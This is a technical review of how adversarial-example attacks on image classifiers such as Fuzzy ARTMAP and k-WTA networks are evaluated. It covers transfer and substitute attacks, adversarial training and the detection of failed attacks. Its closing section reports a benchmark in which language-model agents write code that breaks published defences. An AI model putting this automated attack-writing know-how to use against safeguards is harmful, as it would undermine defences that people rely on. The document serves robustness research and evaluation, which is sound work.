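Neither substitute resembles Fuzzy ARTMAP, and Cairns and colleagues don't explain why they left out one that does. They suggest future work to test whether adversarial examples made on adaptive resonance models also fool convolutional networks. They don't mention transfer from one Fuzzy ARTMAP model to another.

A transfer attack from a second Fuzzy ARTMAP could be very strong under the paper's own assumptions, which give the black-box attacker the target's whole training set with its labels. Most of the MNIST model's categories are single training images, so an attacker with the training set has most of the target's weights. Training the second model on the same images, even in a different order, should reproduce most of the categories, and running WB-Softmax on this copy would be close to a white-box attack on the original. If the attacker didn't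 know the vigilance, a one-nearest-neighbour classifier with L1 distance might work nearly as well as the copy.

The success rates of 12% on EMNIST-Letters and 18% on MNIST are for an attacker who picks a convolutional network, and are poor estimates of what someone with the training data could achieve. A more demanding test of secrecy would give the attacker different images of the same kind.

Papernot and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2016, though not with Fuzzy ARTMAP. They split the MNIST training images into five separate sets of 10,000 and trained one model of each kind on each set. They then made adversarial examples on each model and tested them on the other four of the same kind. For logistic regression, more than 94% of the examples also fooled another model, and for neural networks at least 49% did. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, decision trees and support vector machines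 were more resistant, and examples fooled the model they were made on far more often than the other four.

Nearest-neighbour models may show this resistance because each one stored different digits. An image that has moved towards a wrong digit in one model may have no close wrong digit in another. This explanation is more likely than the one Papernot and colleagues suggest, that nearest neighbours and decision trees may owe their resistance to being non-differentiable. A transfer attack never differentiates its target, and the attacker had already made the source model differentiable with a soft-min over the stored examples. If this difference in stored digits is the cause, a Fuzzy ARTMAP substitute would work best when it shares the target's training images.

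### Nearest neighbours as source and target

The same study tested transfer between different kinds of model, with one model of each kind trained on 50,000 digits. Papernot and colleagues attacked the nearest-neighbour classifier, the neural network and the logistic regression using FGSM with a budget of 0.25, and adjusted their attack on the support vector machine to make changes of the same average size. They could not do this for the decision-tree attack, which made changes about a tenth as large.

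The nearest-neighbour classifier and the neural network resisted adversarial examples made on other kinds of model. The other classifiers were much easier to fool. For instance, the support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the examples made on logistic regression, and the decision tree misclassified 87.42%.

Examples made on the nearest-neighbour classifier with the soft-min transferred well to the decision tree but less well to the neural network. The tree misclassified at least 47.20% of the examples from every source model, and the network misclassified at most 38.27% from any source.

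The resistance of nearest neighbours to transfer matches the low transfer rates for Fuzzy ARTMAP on MNIST, as expected, since the two classifiers are similar at high vigilance. But WB-Softmax fooled the Fuzzy ARTMAP model on 89% of the images, so resistance to transfer from other kinds of model is weak evidence of robustness. The 2016 attacks also took only one step, and iterated attacks might have produced a different matrix of transfer rates.

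### Substitutes that learn from the target

An attacker who can query the target can train the substitute on the target's own labels, so that the substitute copies the target's mistakes. Papernot and colleagues began with only 100 digits that the target had not seen in training. They had the target label these digits, trained a substitute on them, and made a slightly altered copy of each digit in a direction given by the substitute's gradient. They then had the target label the copies, retrained the substitute on the larger set, and repeated the cycle.

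After nine rounds of this, a neural-network substitute agreed with the nearest-neighbour classifier on 81.83% of test digits. Reversing the direction of the alterations every three rounds raised agreement to 85.67%. Altering only a random sample of digits in the later rounds cut the number of queries from 102,400 to 3,600, with agreement still at 82.46%. A logistic regression substitute agreed with the target on only about 71%.

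Agreement on ordinary digits doesn't show that the two models have similar boundaries in the directions an attack would follow. Papernot and colleagues attacked digit classifiers they had trained on two commercial services, rather than using these substitutes to attack the nearest-neighbour classifier. With a perturbation budget of 0.3 and 800 queries, Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the adversarial examples made with a logistic regression substitute, and Google's misclassified 88.94%.

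The Amazon result suggests that a substitute of the same type as its target can fool it with fewer queries, at least for models as simple as logistic regression, which Amazon's documentation later showed its service used. The neural-network substitute fooled that classifier only 87.44% of the time after the same 800 queries. With 6,400 queries, both substitutes reached about 96%.

*Beware the Black-Box* applied the same method to k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) networks, using an ordinary convolutional network with ReLUs as the substitute. One attacker trained the substitute on the original images with their true labels. A stronger attacker instead labelled the images by querying the target, and added altered copies over four rounds. With the full CIFAR-10 training set, the last round would use 400,000 labelled images. The attacker makes these queries only once, whereas Square, at 5,000 queries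 per image, would use as many to attack 80 images.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the momentum iterative method, an attack related to PGD that carries part of each step's direction into the next. The ordinary network has no defence. In every row except the first, the attack used a substitute trained on the target's own labels.

| Labels for the substitute | Share of training images | Ordinary network (%) | k-WTA network (%) |
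|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 38.4 | 38.5 |
| Target's labels | 1% | 79.3 | 77.5 |
| Target's labels | 25% | 59.7 | 33.9 |
| Target's labels | 50% | 42.6 | 18.5 |
| Target's labels | 75% | 39.2 | 14.9 |
| Target's labels | 100% | 25.9 | 13.5 |

With true labels, the k-WTA network was no harder to fool than the ordinary one. When the attacker had at least a quarter of the training images and used the target's labels, the k-WTA network was easier to fool, by 12 to 26 percentage points. The pattern on Fashion-MNIST was similar but weaker. The k-WTA network's accuracy fell from 36.3% with true labels to 6.3% with the target's labels and the full training set, while the ordinary network's fell from 35.1% to 11.1%.

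These results contradict Xiao and colleagues' report that k-WTA made networks more resistant to transfer attacks. *Beware the Black-Box* describes the defence as about equal to or slightly worse than an ordinary network, and attributes the slight loss on CIFAR-10 to a difference in software that lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 5 points. A 5-point drop is too small to explain a deficit of up to 26 points, and it doesn't explain why the two networks nearly tied when the attacker used true labels. The cause is unknown.

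The transfer attack works on k-WTA because the substitute has none of the target's jumps. The attacker trains a smoother network on the target's labels and follows that network's gradients, which avoids the erratic gradients that hindered PGD. *Beware the Black-Box* runs no white-box attack on k-WTA and does not state the budget for its main attacks, so its 13.5% can't be compared with the 0% that Tramèr and colleagues reached.

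Learning from the target's labels would help less against Fuzzy ARTMAP if the attacker queried only training images. A model that stores nearly every training image as its own category will nearly always label it correctly, so the attacker would mostly get back labels they already had. They would need to query new images, such as the altered copies, to learn where the boundaries are.

Transfer attacks did not beat WB-Softmax in any of the published comparisons on Fuzzy ARTMAP, though they came within 2 points on USPS. They did beat Papernot and McDaniel's adaptive attack on DkNN, but there the substitute was unusually good because it was the target's own underlying network.

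### Defences that change places

The choice of attack also affects which defence appears to work. Cairns and colleagues tested several forms of adversarial training, in which Fuzzy ARTMAP learns altered images together with their correct labels. Three of them are enough to show the problem:

- **Offline training** first trains the model on the original images. It then makes an adversarial version of every image against that fixed model, and the model learns them all.
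- **Online training** makes each adversarial image against the current model, just after the model has learned the original, and the model learns it at once.
- **Two-stage selective training** is also online, but the model learns only the adversarial images that fool it. The budgets range from 0.05 to 0.15 in the first stage and from 0.15 to 0.35 in the second.

The training attacks all used WB-Softmax. Cairns and colleagues summarise the results by averaging robust accuracy over budgets from 0.05 to 0.35, which they calculate as the area under the curve of robust accuracy against budget, divided by the width of that range. The table gives this average, in percent, first under transfer from the plain convolutional network and then under WB-Softmax.

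| Training | USPS | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | EMNIST-Letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 48.4 / 21.7 | 92.1 / 61.5 | 79.8 / 24.4 | 92.8 / 37.1 |
| Offline | 63.8 / 12.6 | 89.2 / 14.8 | 82.1 / 14.9 | 80.5 / 13.0 |
| Online | 57.3 / 25.9 | 88.2 / 51.2 | 79.9 / 34.0 | 79.5 / 26.9 |
| Two-stage selective | 59.4 / 28.2 | 93.7 / 64.5 | 80.5 / 41.3 | 90.7 / 39.8 |

Of the seven training methods in the study, including the four in the table, offline training is the best under transfer and the worst under WB-Softmax on both USPS and Fashion-MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, it also had the highest accuracy under transfer from the regularised substitute, so the reversal doesn't depend on using the weaker substitute.

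The evidence is clearer on USPS than on Fashion-MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, the transfer scores in the table span only 2.3 points, so there is little to separate the methods, while the WB-Softmax scores span 26.4. On USPS, offline training appears to add 15.4 points of robustness under transfer but removes 9.1 under WB-Softmax. On MNIST and EMNIST-Letters, offline training did worse than no defence under both attacks, so someone relying on the transfer results would not have chosen it, but would still have greatly underestimated the harm. At a budget of 0.30 on MNIST, it lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 81.1% under transfer, and from 31.7% to zero under WB-Softmax.

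Two-stage selective training had the highest average under WB-Softmax on every dataset, though on MNIST and EMNIST-Letters it gained only about 3 points over the undefended model. Its scores are less conclusive than the low scores for offline training, because the two-stage model was trained on the same kind of attack used to test it. A different adaptive loss might lower the two-stage model's scores, but further tests would not change the finding that the offline model is vulnerable to WB-Softmax.

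### How training can help the attacker

Cairns and colleagues attribute the failure of offline training to stale examples. The adversarial images target the model as it was before training on them, and that training moves the boundaries. A one-dimensional example shows how this can make a model robust to old attacks but vulnerable to new ones.

Suppose the model stores one image of class A at 0.2 and one of class B at 0.8, so the boundary is at 0.5. With a budget of 0.35, the offline attack moves the A image to 0.55 and the B image to 0.45. At a vigilance of 0.9 the model stores both as new categories with their true labels. It now has four categories, in the order A, B, A, B, with boundaries at 0.325, 0.5 and 0.675.

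| Attack on the A image at 0.2 | New position | Label before training | Label after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move by 0.35 | 0.55 | B | A |
| Move by 0.15 | 0.35 | A | B |

The old adversarial image no longer works, because the model has stored that point as A. A transfer attack that moves the image by the full budget also fails if the substitute still has its boundary at 0.5. But the smallest change that fools the model has dropped from just over 0.3 to just over 0.125. An attacker who looks at the current categories will find the B category at 0.45 and move the image near it.

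The example also suggests that staleness is only part of the problem. The A image became more vulnerable because training placed a B category between it and the old boundary, and training on a fresh adversarial image can do this as easily as training on a stale one. Online training, which generates its adversarial images against the current model, also lowered the WB-Softmax scores on MNIST and EMNIST-Letters below those of the undefended models.

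Measurements on USPS are consistent with this. Cairns and colleagues tracked the smallest separation between any two categories of different classes during selective adversarial training. For categories that each store one image, this is the average difference per pixel between the two images. It fell from 0.036 to 0.008 as the number of categories grew from about 6,000 to 11,400. This measure covers only the closest pair, so it doesn't show how many images became easier to attack, but it confirms that training can bring different classes much closer together.

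### Attacking the model in use

For models that learn from a stream, Cairns and colleagues require the evaluator to make every attack against f_T, the model after it has processed the last training image, and to measure the attack's success on f_T. This applies regardless of which earlier models supplied the adversarial images for training. They present the rule as a methodological principle, not a theorem, and argue that a real attacker faces the model in use rather than an earlier version.

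The rule matters for ordinary networks too, but they usually stop changing before anyone evaluates them. Fuzzy ARTMAP can add a category after a single image, and the new category can change the label of every nearby input. An adversarial image made against an earlier version may therefore fail on f_T even though a slightly different one would succeed, as in the one-dimensional example.

The comparison of defences supports the rule only indirectly. Its transfer attacks came from a convolutional network rather than an earlier version of Fuzzy ARTMAP, so the results combine the effect of using a different kind of model with the effect of the target model having changed. To separate the two, an evaluator could make WB-Softmax images against the model before adversarial training and test them on the model afterwards. If the offline-trained model resisted those images but not new ones made against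 it, the score would be misleading because the images were out of date. Cairns and colleagues do not report this test.

The same problem arises when a model keeps learning after its evaluation, because the published score then applies to an earlier version. Repeating the attack takes a lot of computation. The largest defended model in the study, for EMNIST-Letters, has 228,000 categories, so 20 steps of WB-Softmax take about 7 billion comparisons per image at each budget.

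## Telling a robust model from a failed attack

A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, because anyone can run the altered image through the model and see the wrong label. A failed attack means either that no adversarial image exists within the budget or that the attack missed one. A discontinuous decision makes these hard to tell apart, because an image that stopped just short of a boundary gets the same label as one that never moved. A surrogate loss can measure the attack's progress, but improving that loss does not always bring the image closer to a change of label.

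Pintor and colleagues describe a fragile network that looked robust only because of the loss used in the attack. They trained an MNIST network by defensive distillation, which saturates the softmax so that the computed gradients vanish. PGD left the network with 95% accuracy. When they attacked the logits instead of the softmax output, accuracy fell to 1%.

### Four checks on the ARTMAP attack

Cairns and colleagues list four checks, adapted from the warning signs of Athalye and colleagues. FGSM must have some success, PGD must do at least as well as FGSM, white-box attacks must match or beat transfer attacks, and accuracy must fall smoothly as the budget grows. A weak attack can pass each of these checks. In their results, Cairns and colleagues replace the FGSM check with the comparison between the smooth loss and a hard version, and they report a pass for every check on all four datasets.

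The FGSM check detects a missing gradient. If an attacker differentiates the label, FGSM returns every image unchanged, so it never succeeds. Other results in the same paper suggest that WB-Softmax passes this check on USPS, where FGSM left the undefended model with an average accuracy of 72.0% across the budgets.

But the gradient can vanish for only some of the images. Suppose an attacker sets τ = 0.001 and uses 32-bit arithmetic, so that the gradient vanishes when the true class leads by more than about 0.088. Of 100 images, 30 have a lead of 0.05 and 70 have a lead of 0.12. The two stored digits that compete for each image differ in 200 of 784 pixels, so a budget of 0.35 can reduce the lead by up to 0.179, which is enough to cause misclassification of all 100 images. FGSM causes misclassification of the 30 images with the smaller lead and returns the other 70 unchanged. The check passes,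 and the model appears to be 70% robust.

Comparing PGD with FGSM detects a loss surface so jagged that PGD's small steps get stuck where FGSM's single long step would not. PGD passed this check easily on USPS, where it cut average accuracy to 18.6%. However, both attacks follow the same loss, so the check can miss a loss that misdirects both.

Attacks that use the GLVQ loss can pass both checks and still miss vulnerable images. With a correct prototype at 0.3, a wrong one at 0.7 and a budget of 0.35, images at 0.2 and 0.4 are both vulnerable. From 0.2, the loss leads FGSM, and PGD without a random start, away from the boundary, so both attacks fail. From 0.4, the loss rises towards the boundary, and both succeed. Each attack therefore fools the model on one of the two images, which is enough to pass both checks.

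The transfer check detects a white-box gradient that is less useful than one from an unrelated network. A weak transfer attack makes the check easy to pass, and Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. On MNIST, the better substitute fooled Fuzzy ARTMAP on 19% of images, so a white-box attack with a 20% success rate would pass, even though WB-Softmax reaches 89%.

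On USPS, where transfer attacks are nearly as strong as WB-Softmax, the check would catch a temperature of 0.10 but not one of 0.02. At 0.02, WB-Softmax narrowly passes with a budget of 0.35, but with a budget of 0.20 it succeeds much less often than at the default temperature. Cairns and colleagues ran their checks with a budget of 0.35, where almost any reasonable attack on USPS works.

The last check is to measure accuracy at increasing budgets. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so true robust accuracy can never rise with the budget. If the measured accuracy rises or levels off early, the attack is probably failing to use the extra budget. But this check misses an attack that wastes the same share of every budget, because its curve is still smooth. Suppose a model's true accuracy falls linearly from 100% with no attack to zero at ε = 0.2. An attack that has the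 correct sign at only three quarters of the relevant pixels needs twice the budget, so its curve is just as smooth but still shows 50% accuracy at ε = 0.2.

The ARTMAP checks omit two of the original five signs: random sampling finds adversarial examples, and an attack with no budget limit still fails on some images. With ε = 1 the attacker can turn any image into any other, so an adversarial image always exists and any failure is due to the attack. The unlimited-budget test would be useful for the 11% of MNIST images that survive WB-Softmax at 0.35. If the attack also failed on them at ε = 1, their survival at 0.35 would be little evidence of robustness.

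Masking can occur without any of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues tested Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise inside a network and shows none of them. On 100 ImageNet classes with a budget of 4/255, one noisy network had 60.6% accuracy under ten steps of PGD, compared with 50.9% for the same design without noise. When they averaged 25 gradients at each step, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%, so the noise had made the network slightly easier to fool.

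*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) criticises such checklists for treating masking as either present or absent, and proposes ways to measure its extent. Plotting the loss around an image can also help. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a loss surface so spiky that plain gradient descent was unlikely to succeed. Switching off the defence's random preprocessing made the surface much smoother, but it still had a local minimum that could trap an attack.

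### Six indicators of a failed attack

Pintor and colleagues examine how an attack behaves on each image instead of comparing success rates. They define six indicators of attack failure and propose a fix for each.

| Indicator | Sign of failure | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or the software returns an error | Replace the faulty derivative, as in BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points within a Euclidean distance of 0.001 | Average over noisy copies |
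| Silent success | The last image does not fool the model, but an earlier one did | Return the best image |
| Incomplete optimisation | The best loss so far improved in the last ten steps by at least 1% of its total range | Change the step size or take more steps |
| Transfer failure | The image fools the substitute that the attacker differentiated, but not the real model | Put the missing parts of the model into the loss |
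| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no budget limit | Change the loss |

The attacker checks the first two indicators on a small sample of images before the attack, because either fault would make a full run pointless. The attacker then runs the attack, checks the next three indicators, and repeats the attack on the affected images. The last indicator is for attacks that still fail when the others show nothing wrong.

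Several faults can combine in one attack, as they did against the k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) network. Pintor and colleagues reproduced the original style of evaluation, running 50 steps of PGD on 100 CIFAR-10 images, and the network kept 67% accuracy. They checked ten images for instability and found it in all ten. The loss changed by 41% on average within the tiny test radius, compared with 2% for an ordinary network. The attack was still improving on 11% of images when it stopped, and it failed on four of ten images even without a budget limit.

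The attack had also discarded successes on 23% of images. If that share refers to all 100 images, returning the best image alone would have lowered accuracy from 67% to 44%. Returning the best image, taking more steps and averaging over noisy copies together lowered it to 9%. The repaired attack was still improving on 6% of images and failed on two of ten images without a budget limit, so 9% may be too high. Two of AutoAttack's component attacks, which don't average over noise, left accuracy at 35% and 28%.

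Cairns and colleagues do not report these indicators for WB-Softmax. The instability indicator would not detect a problem there, because on MNIST at a vigilance of 0.9, moving an image by a Euclidean distance of 0.001 changes any choice value by at most 0.00004, which changes the loss by less than 1% at τ = 0.01. The transfer-failure indicator would be more informative. With the softmax version of the model as the substitute, it would flag images for which many losing categories together outweigh the winner, giving a wrong class the largest share while the real model still outputs the right label.

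### Successes lost along the way

Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used attack libraries (CleverHans, Foolbox, Torchattacks and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) returned the last image even if only an earlier one had fooled the model, and so discarded successful attacks. AutoAttack returns the original image when it finds no adversarial one. This makes it unsuitable for transfer attacks, because an altered image that fails on the substitute might still fool the target.

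The WB-Softmax algorithm printed in Cairns and colleagues' paper also returns its last image. A model with a single pixel shows how this can make the attack fail. Suppose the true class has stored values at 0.40 and 0.49, and a wrong class has one at 0.44. The model misclassifies every input between 0.42 and 0.465. The original input is 0.40, the random start is 0.48, and the budget is 0.2, which makes each step 0.05.

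At 0.48 the gradient points left, towards the wrong class, and the attack moves to 0.43, which the model misclassifies. The stored value at 0.44 is to the right of 0.43, so the attack steps back to 0.48, which the model classifies correctly. It alternates between these two points and returns 0.48 after 20 steps. The evaluation therefore counts the image as robust, even though the attack reached a misclassified point ten times.

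If the experiments used the algorithm as printed, the published success rates may be too low. For undefended models at a budget of 0.35, the error can only be small, because few images survive the attack. It could be larger for defended models, because more images survive. After two-stage selective training, the MNIST model kept 45.8% accuracy at a budget of 0.30. Adversarial training can also bring stored values of different classes close together, which caused the problem in the example. The fault may therefore inflate the scores of defended models more than those of undefended ones.

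### A stronger test of Fuzzy ARTMAP

Keeping the best image would add almost no computation, but restarts add more. In the one-pixel example, a random start at 0.43 instead of 0.48 would have succeeded. Tramèr and colleagues say that repeating an attack can often reduce measured accuracy by 10% or more. If a single start has a 30% chance of fooling the model on some image, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five independent starts will fool it.

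An evaluator should also count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. Suppose one attack fools a model on 60 of 100 images and another on 50. Based on the stronger attack alone, robust accuracy is 40%. But if the second attack succeeds on all 40 images that the first missed, robust accuracy is zero. Cairns and colleagues report results for WB-Softmax, the transfer attacks and Square only separately, so the combined figure is unknown.

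With the same rule, an evaluator wouldn't need to choose one temperature. They used τ = 0.01 for every model, although adversarial training nearly doubles the number of categories in some models and changes how closely those categories compete. An evaluator could try several temperatures on each model and accept a success at any of them. This doesn't bias the result, because the evaluator confirms each adversarial image on the real model, however many attempts it took to find.

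Later attempts would add modest computation if they covered only the surviving images. For 1,000 MNIST images, the standard attack takes 20,000 steps and leaves about 110 survivors at a budget of 0.35. Trying five temperatures with five random starts each would add 24 runs on those survivors, or at most 52,800 steps. For categories that store a single image, the exact candidate test could then settle most of the remaining cases.

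### Attacks written by language models

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to the defence. The work of Pintor and colleagues partly supports this. They describe the two repairs that require a new loss as hard to automate, although a program can make other repairs, such as returning the best image or adding steps.

Programs that choose among existing attacks have had some success, as Yao and colleagues showed on k-WTA networks. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), which is unrelated to adaptive resonance theory, combines more than 50 attacks with an automatic screen for gradient masking. The screen was correct in 92% of the configurations it flagged, but this figure doesn't show how many masked models it missed.

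Agents built on language models can go further, because they can write new code. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 75 implementations of image-classifier defences. Of these, 51 came from real research code and 24 from a self-study course that had rewritten published defences to be easy to analyse. The agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within a fixed budget. It breaks a defence if accuracy falls below half its original value.

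General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so Carlini and colleagues built an agent that works in four stages. The table shows how many of the 51 research implementations it got through each stage with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best single model in their first round of tests.

| Stage | Completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model on an image | 31 |
| Make the model differentiable | 22 |
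| Attack with FGSM | 13 |
| Attack with PGD | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures came at the first stage, before gradients mattered. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version lacks. The later failures more closely resemble the problem posed by a hard winner-take-all output. Some defences contained a step with no obvious differentiable replacement. In one case the agent made up a gradient that returned the sum of the pixels, which was nonzero but useless for an attack. When a gradient existed but pointed the wrong way, the agent never found the right fix.

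Giving the agents a published attack on the defence did not significantly improve their results, so a lack of ideas was not their main difficulty. In the conference version of the paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report better results with newer models. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research implementations and 79% of the course versions, and the strongest ensemble of agents broke 37% and 87%.

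The 2020 claim, taken literally, is therefore wrong, because agents have broken real defences without a person designing each attack. But breaking a defence in this benchmark is easier than measuring its robustness. The attacks that Xiao and colleagues ran on their own ordinarily trained k-WTA network would count as a break, even though a better attack removed accuracy that theirs had left. An agent could likewise halve a model's accuracy with a poor surrogate loss and still badly overestimate its remaining robustness.

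The 37% also understates what automation can do. Some of the unbroken defences may be robust, in which case no attack could reach 100%. The models in these tests are from 2025 or earlier, and much more capable ones have since replaced them.
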